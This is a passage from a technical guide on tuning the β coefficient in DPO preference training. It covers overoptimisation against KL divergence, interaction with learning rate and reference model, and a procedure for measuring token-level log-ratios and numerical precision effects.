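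The choice of β can also change how DPO compares with other methods. ORPO, which uses no reference model, had outperformed Zephyr and scored 14.7 on the same benchmark in a comparable setting. Liu's DPO model scored 16.25 at β = 0.01, which put DPO ahead. The gap is only 1.55 points, but it shows that comparing a method with DPO at a single default β is not very informative.

### Quality against KL divergence

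The scaling-law study by Rafailov and colleagues, in which win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, also shows how β interacts with training time and model size. They describe β as setting a "KL budget", with a smaller β giving a larger budget. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

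They repeated this for seven values of β and three losses, which gives 63 training runs. Each loss is a function of βm, the same quantity as in DPO:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Where the push towards a larger margin ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | never, but it fades |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | at m = 1/β, after which it reverses |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | at m = 1/β |

For each model, they sampled summaries for 256 held-out posts, estimated the KL divergence from the reference, and asked GPT-4 whether it preferred the model's summary or the one in the dataset. They also tested four intermediate checkpoints from each run. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall shape of the results is stronger evidence than any single score.

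The rise and fall appeared with all three losses, and also with the forward KL estimated from the chosen summaries. Most of the weakly constrained 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of the training pass, so a developer who saved only the final checkpoint would have missed their best versions and might have blamed β for a decline partly caused by too much training.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger models did, and its quality started to fall almost immediately. A β chosen on a small model may therefore be far from the best value for a larger one. Size is not the only factor, however, because in Liu's results a larger model collapsed at a β where the smallest did not.

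IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β and overoptimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss stops increasing the margin at the same point as IPO's, so a limit on the margin is probably not enough to explain IPO's advantage. IPO also pulls a margin back once it exceeds 1/β, which SLiC does not. This may explain the difference, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test it.

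DPO and SLiC again overoptimised in a second setting, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

### Length accounts for only part of the decline

Longer answers are an obvious possible cause of overoptimisation, because people and models often prefer them and DPO amplifies this preference. Rafailov and colleagues compared standard DPO with a length-corrected version on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction gave higher win rates once they accounted for length, but the corrected model still overoptimised, possibly more than the standard one, and did worse over part of the KL range. A length-controlled benchmark is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove the need to check for a decline in win rate.

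They also measured how well the length of a sampled summary predicted its response log-ratio. Length predicted more of the variation in smaller models and in models under a tighter KL budget. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because a sum over tokens grows with length whenever the average token log-ratio is not zero. The result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that a smaller β generally led to longer outputs, because the two studies measured different things. A model with a weak constraint can write longer answers while the differences between its log-ratios depend less on length.

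### Why a small β might hurt

Rafailov and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The first is that the loss, as described earlier, allows solutions that favour responses outside the data. To show this, they trained a small network on a tree of choices, with three options at each step and a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to paths outside the data, with similar results at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1 gave noticeably different outcomes, which is a good reason to train the best settings in a sweep with more than one random seed.

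The second explanation concerns β directly. DPO's implicit reward gives a value to every partial answer, which depends on the values of its possible continuations. If u is the value of a continuation, including the reward for its next token, the value V of the partial answer is

$$V=\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\!\left[e^{u/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the reference model's next-token probabilities. For a large β this is close to the ordinary average of u, and for a small β it approaches the maximum.

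Suppose the reference model assigns 99% of its probability to continuations worth 0 and the remaining 1% to one that the network wrongly values at 1. The value of the partial answer is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. At a small β, a single error about a rare continuation almost completely determines the value.

This would explain how a model can fit the preference pairs well and still write poor answers. It is still an interpretation, because Rafailov and colleagues did not test it separately from the other explanation.

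### Learning rate and β together

A more recent sweep shows a narrow optimum for plain DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for one pass on about 209,000 preference pairs, with β at 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. They scored it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The average was highest near 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values, ending in the near-total loss at 0.002 mentioned earlier. Scores declined in all four areas, but least in mathematics. On the same data, their reweighted version of DPO kept improving as β fell to 0.002, so the best β also depends on the loss function.

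The optimum β near 0.02 is similar to Liu's, although the benchmarks are very different. But Dutulescu and colleagues ran the sweep at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the 2 × 10⁻⁶ they used for DPO in their main comparison, so 0.02 is the optimum for the higher learning rate.

To show how much this might matter, the table repeats the previous section's toy calculation of one pair's margin for the original learning rate and for one-fifth of it, with the same number of steps.

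| β | Margin at the original learning rate | Margin at one-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 116 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 163 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 251 | 56 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 makes the margin about six times larger at the higher rate but only 2.4 times larger at the lower rate. At the lower rate, even an arbitrarily small β could not take the margin past 58 nats within the same training time, and the margin at the lowest β is only about half of what the higher rate reaches at β = 0.02.

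These suggest that at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ the best β could be well below 0.02 and the collapse much milder, though they are not predictions for a real model. Dutulescu and colleagues ran plain DPO at that rate only with β = 0.1, which raised the average from 39.86 to 41.02. That training may have been too gentle for the model to reach its best score.

Some developers tune one setting at a time. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) first compared learning rates at β = 0.2, then values of β at the best learning rate, on a paraphrase recognition task. The differences were modest, so the order of tuning may not have mattered there. The best learning rate was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller one might have been better.

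Tuning the learning rate first can lock in a value that suits only the initial β. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) varied both β and the learning rate, and trained every model for one pass over the data.

A full grid of five β values and three learning rates needs 15 runs. One plain run in the setting of Dutulescu and colleagues takes about 40 GPU-hours, so the grid would take about 600, plus scoring. The developer can instead run all five β values at the middle learning rate, then repeat only the best value and its two neighbours at the other two rates, which takes 11 runs. If the best β at a new learning rate is the lowest or highest of the three, the developer should extend the search in that direction.

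### What open recipes use

For several years, β = 0.1 was the usual choice. The recipe in *OLMo* (2024), which follows Tulu 2, pairs it with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three passes through the data. The current generation, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), uses a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, and sets β to 5 for all the models in the table.

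| Model or experiment | Loss | β | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMo* | plain DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Main comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues | plain DPO | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

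A β of 5 in the length-normalised loss is a much weaker constraint than a β of 5 in plain DPO. If both responses have n tokens, the length-normalised loss is the same as the plain loss with a coefficient of β/n. With 300 tokens, a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.017 in plain DPO, close to the best values in the sweeps by Liu and by Dutulescu and colleagues. With 1,000 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.005. The Think models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and for a response of 10,000 tokens the equivalent is 0.0005.

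This is smaller than any β in the plain-DPO sweeps of Liu and of Dutulescu, where performance had already collapsed at larger values. It probably works for the Think models partly because their learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is about 12 times lower than the Instruct model's. A long response can also have a larger total log-ratio without any single token changing much. At β = 5, the loss has almost stopped pushing the two responses apart when the chosen response's average token log-ratio is 0.8 nats above the rejected one's, whatever their lengths. Because this is an average, a few tokens could still account for most of the difference.

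Ettinger and colleagues kept β fixed and varied the learning rate and the amount of data, and performance rose to an optimum and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall, but they varied how far the model moved in a different way. A developer with a limited budget could also fix a reasonable β and sweep the learning rate, as long as the sweep goes far enough to find the decline.

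### The reference model is part of the choice

A sweep's results apply only to the reference model used in it. Most developers use the starting model as the reference, but DPO works with any fixed model. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40).

| Model in training | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
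|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral | Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

The Mistral model scored 20.25 with Mistral v0.2 as the reference and 16.25 with itself as the reference. The best β was 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. With Llama 3 as the reference, Tulu 2 also did best at β = 1, but its score of 11.17 is within sampling error of the 10.46 it reached with itself as the reference. The other two pairings did worse than using the starting model as the reference. With Mistral v0.2 as the reference, Tulu 2 degenerated even at β = 0.1, the standard setting, and at larger values it scored lower than before DPO.

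The much larger β follows naturally from the definition of the margin. Rearranging it gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}+m$$

so the trained model's preference between the two responses is the reference model's preference plus the margin. When the starting model is the reference, the margin begins at zero and all the improvement has to come from increasing it. This takes a small β, because at β = 1 the best margin for a pair with a 75% preference is only 1.1 nats. A stronger reference may already prefer the better response by many nats more than the starting model does. Training then has to raise the trained model's preference to that level first, and a large β asks for little beyond it.

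Another experiment fits this account. Liu and colleagues trained the original Mistral model again, using their best DPO-tuned Mistral model as the reference. The best β was again 1, with a score of 16.75, about the same as the reference's. The results with Llama 3 fit less well, because neither model came near Llama 3's score, even at large values of β.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model has to be similar to the model being trained, for example by sharing its architecture or pretraining data. Mistral v0.2 comes from the same base model as their Mistral model, and Llama 3 is a successor to Llama 2, which Tulu 2 is built on. Their suggestion is plausible, but they inferred it from four pairings after seeing the results, and they call for better ways to measure similarity.

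The practical gain from a stronger reference is also uncertain. Mistral v0.2 is the same size as the model being trained and already scored as well as the best model trained with it as the reference, so using it directly would have been simpler.

Changing the reference model also changes how to interpret a log-ratio. If the reference is the starting model, every log-ratio is zero before training, so a large value later is an effect of training. With any other reference, some tokens may have extreme log-ratios before the first step. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 tokenise text differently, so DPO can compare the probabilities they assign to whole responses, but token log-ratios between them are undefined.

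## Measuring log-ratios token by token

A developer can check whether a few tokens have become thousands of times less likely by running the trained model and the reference model over the same text and comparing the probability each gives to every token. A β sweep identifies the settings at which a model's answers deteriorate, but its scores don't show these token-level changes, and the DPO loss and the reverse KL hardly reveal them either.

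### The procedure

The measurement takes one forward pass per model over each response.

1. Take a few hundred preference pairs that the training run did not use, and write each response out in the chat format of the training run, with its prompt before it and the end marker after it.
2. Convert this text to token IDs once and feed the same IDs to both models.
3. At each position, convert each model's logits to log-probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic and read off the value for the token that actually comes next.
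4. Drop the positions that belong to the prompt or to padding, but keep the end marker.
5. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's.
6. Save each difference in its own row with the token, its position, the response it came from, whether that response was chosen or rejected, and the reference model's log-probability.
7. Repeat the measurement with the reference model in both roles and a different batch size in the second pass. Any difference from zero is numerical noise.

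In pseudocode, steps 2 to 6 are:

```
for pair in heldout_pairs:
    for label in ["chosen", "rejected"]:
        prompt = tokenize(pair.prompt)
        ids = prompt + tokenize(pair[label]) + [end_marker]
        new = log_softmax(float32(trained(ids)))
        ref = log_softmax(float32(reference(ids)))
        for i in range(len(prompt), len(ids)):
            t = ids[i]
            save(pair.id, label, i - len(prompt), t,
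                 new[i-1, t] - ref[i-1, t],   # token log-ratio
                 ref[i-1, t])                 # reference log-probability
```

The index is i − 1 because a model's output at each position is its prediction for the next token. Code that gets this wrong reads the probabilities of the wrong tokens, and the results can still look plausible. As a check, β times the sum of a response's token log-ratios should closely match the implicit reward the training software computes for it.

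The measurement needs to exclude prompt tokens because DPO's loss covers only the response. Suppose a 300-token response has 15 outlier tokens, or 5%, and follows a 700-token prompt whose log-probabilities have barely changed. Including the prompt would lower the measured outlier rate to 1.5%.

Some software pads short responses with the end marker, so code that masks padding by token ID also removes the real end marker. This barely changes the averages, because each response has only one, but it leaves out the token that determines when an answer stops. If training cut off long responses at a length limit, those responses had no end marker, and the measurement should not add one.

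Saving the reference log-probability lets the developer recover the trained model's probability later, since π_θ = π_ref e^ℓ. Saving one row per token instead of averages lets them compute any of the summaries below without running the models again.

### Which text to score

Held-out pairs are the best starting point, because log-ratios on the training pairs also reflect what the model has memorised about those particular responses. The developer should summarise chosen and rejected responses separately, because a log-ratio of −9 in a rejected response lowers the loss, while the same value in a chosen response raises it.

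The trained model's own samples almost never contain the tokens that training has suppressed. Scoring them therefore has the same weakness as the reverse KL, even though they are what users will read.

Held-out pairs have the opposite weakness. Other people or models wrote them, so they don't contain the text that the trained model now prefers, such as extra paragraphs after the reference model would have stopped. Scoring both kinds of text covers suppressed and promoted tokens, as long as the developer keeps the results separate. The samples should come from the model's full distribution, because settings that cut off unlikely tokens change which tokens can appear.

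### Summarising one response

Suppose a response has eight tokens with these log-ratios:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-ratio | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −9.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The eight token log-ratios sum to −10, which is the response log-ratio. Their mean is −1.25, which would suggest that a typical token has lost about 70% of its probability, although only one token has fallen that far. The median, −0.15, describes the typical token well, but it would be the same if the fifth token's log-ratio were −1 or −50.

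The minimum, −9.0, is at the fifth token, which accounts for 90% of the net fall. However, the minimum depends on response length, because longer responses have more chances to contain a very low value. If 1.8% of tokens were below −2 and they occurred at random, a 50-token response would have a 60% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token response a 99.6% chance. This is not a problem when two models score the same held-out responses, but it can bias comparisons between the models' own samples. A model with a smaller β generally writes longer answers, so its minimum would fall even if its rate of extreme tokens stayed the same.

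Another option is to average each vocabulary item's log-ratios over all its occurrences. This shows which tokens training has suppressed in general but hides the context. An item at −9 in one place and 0 in 99 others averages −0.09, while an item that occurs once, at −9, averages −9. In a plot with one point per item, that single occurrence gets as much weight as the full stop's thousands of occurrences.

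An average log-ratio is also easy to misread when the log-ratio varies across contexts. If a token's log-ratio is −20 in half of its occurrences and 0 in the other half, the average is −10. Calling the token 22,000 times less likely would be misleading, because its probability is unchanged in half of its occurrences.

### How the distribution changes with β

Liu and colleagues computed averages per vocabulary item on the UltraFeedback validation set, for models they trained from the same Mistral 7B model with different values of β. Token probabilities generally fell, and a small share of the vocabulary received very different probabilities from the reference model's. That share grew as β shrank.

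Because the starting model and the data were the same at each β, this is good evidence that a weaker KL penalty leads to more extreme token probabilities. It is weaker evidence about how often such tokens occur, since some of the extreme items may have appeared only a few times. Liu and colleagues ranked the most suppressed items among those with at least 100 occurrences. The end marker had fallen furthest, and fell further at smaller β, so at least one common token became more extreme.

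### How much of the fall comes from outliers

Im and colleagues kept each occurrence separate, so it is possible to calculate how much the extreme tokens contribute. They trained their models with DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback. For Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, both at β = 0.03, they counted a token as an outlier if its log-ratio was below −2, meaning it had lost more than 86% of its reference probability. The last four rows of the table were calculated from their figures by multiplication and subtraction.

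| | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Outliers | 2,880 (4.9%) | 1,016 (1.8%) |
| Mean log-ratio, all tokens | −0.296 | −0.159 |
| Mean log-ratio, outliers | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |
| Sum over all tokens | −17,333 | −8,759 |
| Sum over outliers | −11,775 | −5,999 |
| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |
| Mean log-ratio, other tokens | −0.10 | −0.05 |

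In both models, a small minority of tokens accounts for about two-thirds of the net fall, and the other tokens fall by only 0.05 to 0.10 nats on average. OLMo has fewer outliers, but they have fallen further. Its lowest token alone accounts for 0.7% of the net fall across more than 55,000 tokens.

Im and colleagues conclude that a small set of outliers causes most of the loss of likelihood. The 68% supports this less strongly than it appears to, because it is a share of the net fall. Rises at some tokens cancel falls at others, so the lowest tokens can make up a large share of the net fall even without unusual outliers. If OLMo's log-ratios followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (1.38), about 9% of tokens would lie below −2, and their falls would add up to 152% of the net fall. For Mistral, with a standard deviation of 1.06, the same calculation gives 5%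 of tokens and 44% of the net fall.

The depth of the lowest values is better evidence. With these bell curves, the lowest log-ratio would be about −5 for Mistral and −6 for OLMo, but the measured values are −22.6 and −57.4. Dividing the outliers' falls by the sum of all falls, without the rises, would give a more reliable share. In the eight-token example, the falls total 10.3 nats, so the fifth token accounts for 87% of them. The rows the procedure saves are enough to calculate this share.

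Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B at β = 0.01 and plotted the lowest token log-ratio in each response. The distribution of these minimums peaks near −10, while most tokens have log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5. The typical response therefore contains at least one token that has become thousands of times less likely. In a 300-token response, a single token at −10 changes the mean log-ratio by only 0.03 nats, so a training log of mean values would barely show it.

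These results do not show whether the lower β made Llama's outliers deeper, because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining and, in Mistral's case, learning rate. The summaries for Mistral and OLMo also combine chosen and rejected responses into one total per model, so they do not show how much of the fall was on rejected responses, where a fall lowers the loss.

The measurements used between 55,000 and 59,000 tokens, or roughly 200 responses of 300 tokens. That is enough to estimate an outlier rate of 2%, but not the lowest value, which depends on a single token. To estimate uncertainty, a developer should resample whole responses rather than individual tokens, because outliers within a response may share a cause.

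### Fixed and percentile thresholds

A fixed threshold such as −2 lets the number of outliers vary between models, which is usually what a developer wants to compare. A percentile threshold, such as the lowest 5% of tokens, fixes that number in advance, so models can differ only in how low their outliers' log-ratios are.

In the tables of *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, the outlier threshold is −2 for the DPO models above. It is lower for several other models, where the outliers are always 5.0% of the tokens. These numbers fit a rule that uses −2 or the fifth percentile, whichever is lower. Such a rule would cap the outlier rate at 5%.

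This can make very different models look alike. Im and colleagues also trained Mistral with SimPO, a related method without a reference model in its loss:

| Mistral 7B | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 2,880 (4.9%) | 2,933 (5.0%) |
| Threshold | −2.0 | −6.2 |
| Mean log-ratio, outliers | −4.1 | −9.5 |

The outlier counts differ by less than 2%, but 5% of SimPO's tokens are below −6.2, which means many more must be below −2. Someone who compared only the counts would conclude that the two methods produce about the same number of extreme tokens.

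For a sweep over β, it is best to count the tokens whose log-ratio is below each of several fixed values, such as −2, −5 and −10, and to report the fifth percentile of the log-ratios. The counts show how many tokens have fallen that far, and the percentile shows how deep the tail is.

### Numerical precision

Most language models run in one of two 16-bit number formats, FP16 or BF16. FP16 stores more digits, while BF16 covers a much wider range. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the smallest positive number each format can store at full precision is about 0.00006 for FP16 and about 10⁻³⁸ for BF16.

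In FP16, converting logits to probabilities before taking the logarithm can make the log-ratio inaccurate or infinite. If a token with a reference probability of 5% falls by 10 nats, its probability is 0.0000023, which FP16 stores with reduced precision. After a fall of 20 nats, it is about 10⁻¹⁰, which FP16 rounds to zero, and the log-ratio becomes minus infinity. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax prevents this underflow, but it cannot restore precision the logits have already lost. BF16 can represent such small probabilities, but neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit in that range by up to about 0.06.

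Differences between software packages add further noise, even when the weights are identical. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, compared the log-probabilities that its training and sampling software gave to the same tokens with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The mean absolute difference was 0.012 nats in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. The BF16 noise is irrelevant for a token at −9, but over a 300-token response it would add up to about 0.3 nats if the errors were independent and 3.7 if they all had the same sign. Both models should therefore run in the same software and format.

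Numerical noise can also produce false outliers, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a small numerical difference changes the choice of subnetworks, so that a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in another with the same weights, a log-ratio of −6.8. With such a model, the developer should score the most extreme tokens a second time before interpreting them, and check whether the same outliers appear when the reference model is used as both policy and reference.

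The saved model may also differ from the one that the optimiser trained. Training software often keeps 32-bit weights but exports a BF16 copy, and rounding to BF16 discards any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied this in reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each training step changed only 0.4–0.5% of the exported weights. The two versions' log-probabilities came to differ by 0.10 to 0.45 nats per token, depending on the task.

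That is at least as large as the average fall for non-outlier tokens in the Mistral and OLMo models. Gao and Gao did not test DPO, but DPO runs often use even lower learning rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, Adam would have to move a weight of 0.02 in the same direction for about 600 steps before its BF16 value changed. A developer should therefore measure the version of the model that users will get, and record its number format.

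### Models with different tokenisers

When two models split text into different tokens, as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do, a developer can still compare them over stretches of text longer than one token. The developer finds the places where both models have a token boundary, adds up each model's log-probabilities between those places, and subtracts one sum from the other. The result is a log-ratio for a word or short phrase, but it is approximate because each model could also produce the same text from a different sequence of tokens.

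Models that share a tokeniser may still use different chat formats. Before comparing them, it helps to check that the token IDs are identical and that the format suits both models. Otherwise, one model will receive an unfamiliar prompt.

### Ratios and absolute shifts in probability

A log-ratio is the right measure of how a token affects DPO's loss. But what the model writes depends on its probabilities, and a large ratio can correspond to a tiny change in probability. The absolute shift at one token is

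$$\pi_\theta-\pi_{\rm ref}=\pi_{\rm ref}\,(e^{\ell}-1)$$

which a developer can calculate from the saved rows. Adding up the sizes of the shifts over the whole vocabulary and halving the result gives the total variation distance between the two models at that step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models can give to any set of next tokens.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with the two tokens in the first two rows of the table. The other two rows are the fifth and eighth tokens of the eight-token example, with made-up reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90.

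| Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio | Absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | +4.6 | +0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0.0000025 | −9.0 | −0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.7 | −0.45 |

A threshold of 2 nats in either direction would flag the first and third tokens, although the probabilities of the second and fourth changed far more in absolute terms. In the eight-token response, the next-token distribution changed much less at the token that accounts for 90% of the net fall than at the token with a log-ratio of −0.7.

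Qi and colleagues use this argument to criticise proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the model that generated the sample leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. They argue that this restricts rare tokens too much and common tokens too little. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a matching pattern, with ratios close to 1 for tokens that the generating model gave a probability near 1 and widely scattered for unlikely ones.

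Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain the scatter mathematically in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. If r is a sampled token's ratio, the average of |r − 1| is exactly twice the total variation distance. But the variance of |r − 1| contains a term that divides by the token's original probability, so it can become arbitrarily large when rare tokens change. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 1% or less.

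Qi and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this matters for training. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Without a limit on the updates, training eventually collapsed. It remained stable when they blocked only the updates on below-average answers where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. The blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

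The second experiment removed PPO's limit on the ratio for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster. This suggests that large ratios on unlikely tokens often do no harm. However, when only the lower limit was removed, so that the probabilities of these tokens could fall freely, the model improved quickly at first and then declined. Large falls in the probability of unlikely tokens are therefore not always harmless, even in reinforcement learning.

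These thresholds do not carry over directly to DPO. Reinforcement learning compares the model with a recent version of itself on text that this version generated, while DPO compares it with a fixed reference model on fixed text. In both settings, though, a token with a log-ratio below −2 has lost most of its reference probability, so its absolute fall is nearly equal to that probability. A token at −22 with a reference probability of 0.0001 has fallen by only 0.01 percentage points, while a token at −2.5 with a reference probability of 0.8 has fallen by 73 percentage points.

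Im and colleagues do not report reference probabilities for their outliers, so it is unclear how many of the 2,880 in Mistral and 1,016 in OLMo noticeably changed the next-token distribution. Several models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so some of these tokens may have been unlikely under the reference model.

The absolute shift at a single step can also understate a change that repeats over many steps. Suppose the reference model gives the end marker a probability of 2% at each of 200 positions, and training lowers it to 0.01%. The shift is less than 0.02 at every position, so a threshold on absolute shifts would not detect it. But the chance that the answer ends within those 200 positions falls from 98% to 2%. The log-ratio at each position is −5.3, which is large enough to reveal the change.

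Adding up the absolute shifts over the response also reveals small changes spread over many tokens, because 200 shifts of almost 0.02 add up to nearly 4. Similarly, one of the limits Qi and colleagues prove on how much an update can lower the average reward depends on the total variation distances summed over the response. A developer can therefore sort the saved rows by log-ratio and, separately, add up the absolute shifts for each vocabulary item in each response.

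## Judging whether an outlier token is learning, length-seeking or damage

Sorting the saved rows by log-ratio shows which tokens have become far less likely than they were under the reference model. A long list can be a sign of learning, because a few tokens often decide which of two answers is better, and a model that has learned the preference should change most at those tokens. Researchers call this pattern credit assignment. But large changes can also spill over into contexts where the token was right, and some may only make the answers longer.

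### A large fall can be correct

Suppose a model is summarising a post by someone who was offered a job paying $38,000 and, for simplicity, that each number is one token. After the word "offered", the reference model gives "38k" a probability of 0.9 and "250k" a probability of 0.1, and the rest of the summary is the same either way. If the correct summary has a reward one point higher, judges prefer it 73% of the time.

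The optimal policy multiplies the odds of "250k" by e^(−1/β). At β = 0.1 its probability falls to about 0.000005, which is a log-ratio of −9.9, and at β = 0.01 the log-ratio is about −100. The tokens after the mistake have log-ratios of zero, because both models continue the same way from there. The optimal policy therefore has a single outlier with a large negative log-ratio. Because the size of that log-ratio depends on β and the reward gap, no threshold on the log-ratio alone can separate learning from damage.

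In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Reddit summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and introduced two errors by changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. They calculated the implicit reward of every token in both versions. The values changed at the two errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The second error was still detectable when the first was already in the text.

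This is encouraging because the model had only received judgements of whole summaries. The log-ratio divides by the reference model's probability, so the result doesn't just reflect how surprising "250k" was in that context. But the evidence consists of a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye, and they ask for a larger study. They also didn't test whether the credit stays this precise at smaller values of β.

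In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) similarly inspected log-ratios after training GPT-2 Large with DPO to write positive film reviews, but they describe the distribution as inconsistent. Some of the highest log-ratios were on opinion words, such as "pretty" (in "pretty good") and "weak", while others were on isolated words with no clear connection to sentiment. The high value on "weak" is odd. They say a high value means that DPO made the token more likely, but a model that has learned to write positive reviews should make "weak" less likely.

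There is also evidence that the information about which answer is better is concentrated in a small part of the text. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on only the opening portions of responses in preference datasets. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full responses correctly ranked 75.85% of the pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 76.35% for a model trained on the first 40% of each response and 69.92% for one trained on the first quarter. Llama 3.1 8B models trained with DPO on shortened responses also did about as well as models trained on full ones.

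Qi and colleagues found that a DPO model differs from its reference mainly in the early tokens of its answers. This fits credit assignment, since the opening often commits an answer to being right or wrong. A simpler explanation could be that later tokens are easier to predict from the text so far, so any two related models tend to agree on them.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares a chat model with its untuned base model by measuring how highly the base model ranked each token of the chat model's answer at the same position. Im and colleagues cite it as evidence that alignment training mainly affects a small subset of tokens. However, the method covers only tokens that the chat model wrote, so it can detect promoted tokens but not the suppressed ones that make up the outliers in DPO.

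### How an outlier could do damage

In the job-offer example, the log-probability of "250k" should fall by ten nats after a post about an offer of $38,000. The same drop after a post about an offer of $250,000 would be damage, because the model could no longer write the correct summary. This can happen because the network uses the same weights in every context, and the preference data may contain few examples that teach the model when the token is correct.

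Liu and colleagues suggest that instability from extreme log-ratios partly explains why DPO is so sensitive to β. They plotted token log-ratios only for Mistral, but Tulu 2 was the model that collapsed at β = 0.005, so the plots don't show whether it had unusually deep outliers.

In their experiments, the share of validation pairs in which Mistral gave the better response the higher probability rose from 49.5% to 70.4% as β fell from 0.1 to 0.005. At the lowest β, Mistral therefore ranked the paired responses most accurately, but the answers it generated had become worse. The changes in token probabilities may have reflected both real learning and damage.

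### Which tokens become outliers

Im and colleagues sorted the outliers in their Mistral and OLMo models into categories. The table shows the tokens with a log-ratio below −2 after DPO. Its first row combines word fragments with ordinary words, for a reason explained below.

| Kind of token | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words and word fragments | 1,541 (53.5%) | 454 (44.7%) |
| Function words, such as "the" and "is" | 542 (18.8%) | 139 (13.7%) |
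| Punctuation | 351 (12.2%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Single letters, including "a" and "I" | 157 (5.5%) | 54 (5.3%) |
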